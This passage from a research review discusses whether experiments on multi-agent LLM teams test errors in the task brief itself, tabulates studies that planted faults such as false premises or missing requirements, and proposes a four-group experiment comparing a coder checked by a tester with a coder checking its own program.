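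### Which experiments test design errors

Kim and colleagues measured errors in general, as did Huang and colleagues. A contradiction or forgotten fact that Kim and colleagues counted could have begun with a bad brief or with one agent's slip. In MASIF, 2.8 percent of the errors were misunderstandings of the task, an agent's role or its constraints, and 24.5 percent were failed uses of tools, some of which may have been framework faults. But the published figures do not show how often agents corrected each kind.

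ReInBench, FeatureArc and SecondChance also mainly concern errors that agents made while carrying out a task. Some other experiments come closer to design errors because the researchers planted or changed a particular fault:

| Study | Fault | Why it does not settle the question for teams |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Liu and Shu | False premises in reasoning problems | One model worked alone |
| Hwang and colleagues | A flaw in a simulator that the model relied on | One model worked alone, and the review prompt pointed towards the simulator's limitations |
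| Onagh and Nayebi | Requirements missing from the task | People decided the missing requirements |
| Zhou and colleagues | Wrong messages between agents | The experiment compared team layouts, not a correction step |
| Cemri and colleagues | Weak prompts, roles and workflows | People made the repairs, and ChatDev's new workflow allowed extra work |

None of these experiments gives a team a brief known to be wrong and then measures its results with and without a correction step. Such a test would need four groups of runs. In the shop example, half of the jobs would have a brief with the right date rule and half would have one with the wrong rule. For each version of the brief, the coder would work with the tester in half of the jobs and use the same amount of computation to check its own program in the other half. The score would come from the accountant's books.

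If the shared-reference argument is right, the tester will improve the results when the brief is right but make almost no difference when the brief is wrong. In a further group, the tester could receive the accountant's note as well as the brief. If the tester then catches the wrong date rule and can get the brief changed, the gain would show the value of an independent reference separately from that of a second agent.
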